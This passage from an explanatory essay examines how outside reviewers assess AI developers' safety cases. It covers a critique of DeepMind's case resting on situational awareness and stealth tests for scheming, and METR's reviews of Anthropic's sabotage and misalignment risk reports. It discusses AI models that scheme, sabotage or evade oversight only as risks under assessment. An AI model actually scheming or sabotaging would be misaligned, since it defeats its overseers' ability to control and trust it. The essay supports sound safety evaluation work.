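| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence supports claims about the tests better than claims about the model in use, a weakness it shares with the infusion pump's mock-ward trial. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail such a test because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation.

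The reviewers gave no probabilities because any numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Even their verbal judgements were inconsistent. In one appendix they treat two of the five stealth tests as little evidence either way, and in another they count the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

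The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but wrote that "the outputs were not directly useful". This may be partly because the search for doubts had already raised the main finding, that results on these tests might not carry over to real use. The reviewers recommend the exercise if time permits.

The reviewers didn't assess confidence, because that is the last step in Assurance 2.0 and this case had not reached it. The review therefore provides no evidence on whether the newer formulas for confidence work.

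### Arguing the other side

In the last step, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't establish its conclusion. They did not try to show that the model would cause severe harm. They argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on test results in the first, on human oversight in the second, and on evidence about the model alone in the third. In the third, they also argued that a developer needs evidence about its own organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can veto a release.

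The first counter-case includes an objection that would apply to almost any AI safety case built on testing. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers often want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate of one in a billion that way would take about three billion tests, all representative of real use. Other industries rely on understanding how the system works inside, but nobody can yet do this well for a large AI model. The standard may be too strict for a decision about internal use, but DeepMind hadn't proposed a different one.

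### How much credit the method deserves

The reviewers conclude that Assurance 2.0 enabled them to find important problems. The problems seem real, but the evidence that they found them because of the method is weaker. The team had already noticed many of them after pooling notes from a first, unstructured reading, and the people with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. The reviewers write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. But everyone had studied the method the week before, so the first reading doesn't show what they would have found without it.

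At the end, the team reread its first notes and found several significant points that the structured work had never developed. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial. A method with so many steps can distract reviewers from a good early objection.

The review covers one case, and the reviewers divided the work, so they did not measure how often two of them would agree. Bloomfield, who devised Assurance 2.0 with Rushby, helped to design and write the review, and a team with no stake in the method might have reported its benefits differently. Some of the listed faults, such as the use of an either-or argument, count as faults partly because they depart from the guidance for one notation.

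It's also unclear whether DeepMind meant the case to justify a decision. The official model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it did, but the company's framework treats this kind of work as exploratory. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and thanked DeepMind for publishing it. If it was a research paper, DeepMind had no duty to fill many of the gaps, which the reviewers attribute to the state of the field. Their list of gaps would still be useful to the next developer that relies on such a case. Customers would benefit too, since Barrett and colleagues found in their RobotCorp trial that a company building on a general-purpose model needs the developer's safety case to make its own, and that developers don't currently supply one.

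### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports with much more help from the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by its own staff, sample data, written answers and interviews. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on.

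For each main claim, METR rated how rigorous the reasoning was and how adequate the information was, and said whether it agreed. Some of its objections would apply to any safety case. Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts could trick its model as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR thought the two had little to do with each other. METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know what could overturn the conclusion.

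An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The April reviewers wanted this kind of exchange with DeepMind. But it means the public sees the argument only after the reviewers have helped repair it, so the final count is a poor measure of the developer's first attempt.

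METR was also answering a different question from the April reviewers. It called an issue "critical" only if the issue made it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, while the April reviewers asked whether the case established its conclusion. A case can fail to do that even if the conclusion is true. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several subclaims weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

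That is a reasonable way to estimate a risk, but it isn't an assessment of the argument. A few weeks without an incident is the same kind of evidence as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, though METR at least disclosed how much it relied on this evidence.

Some of METR's later findings resemble the missing hazard in the pump case. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) replied that the argument overlooked the possibility of models greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. The company's early warning threshold gave the two sides a specific point to disagree on, because METR found it plausible that those models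 had crossed it.

Access to a company's internal evidence can limit what reviewers are able to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. They had seen only the company's internal report. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can check nearly every objection in the April review against DeepMind's published paper, but for the METR assessment they have to trust METR's account of the evidence it couldn't show.

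OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It says their work will complement its safety cases. Transluce's access includes safety case documentation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He also objects that none of the assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges that norms for such assessments "have yet to be standardized".
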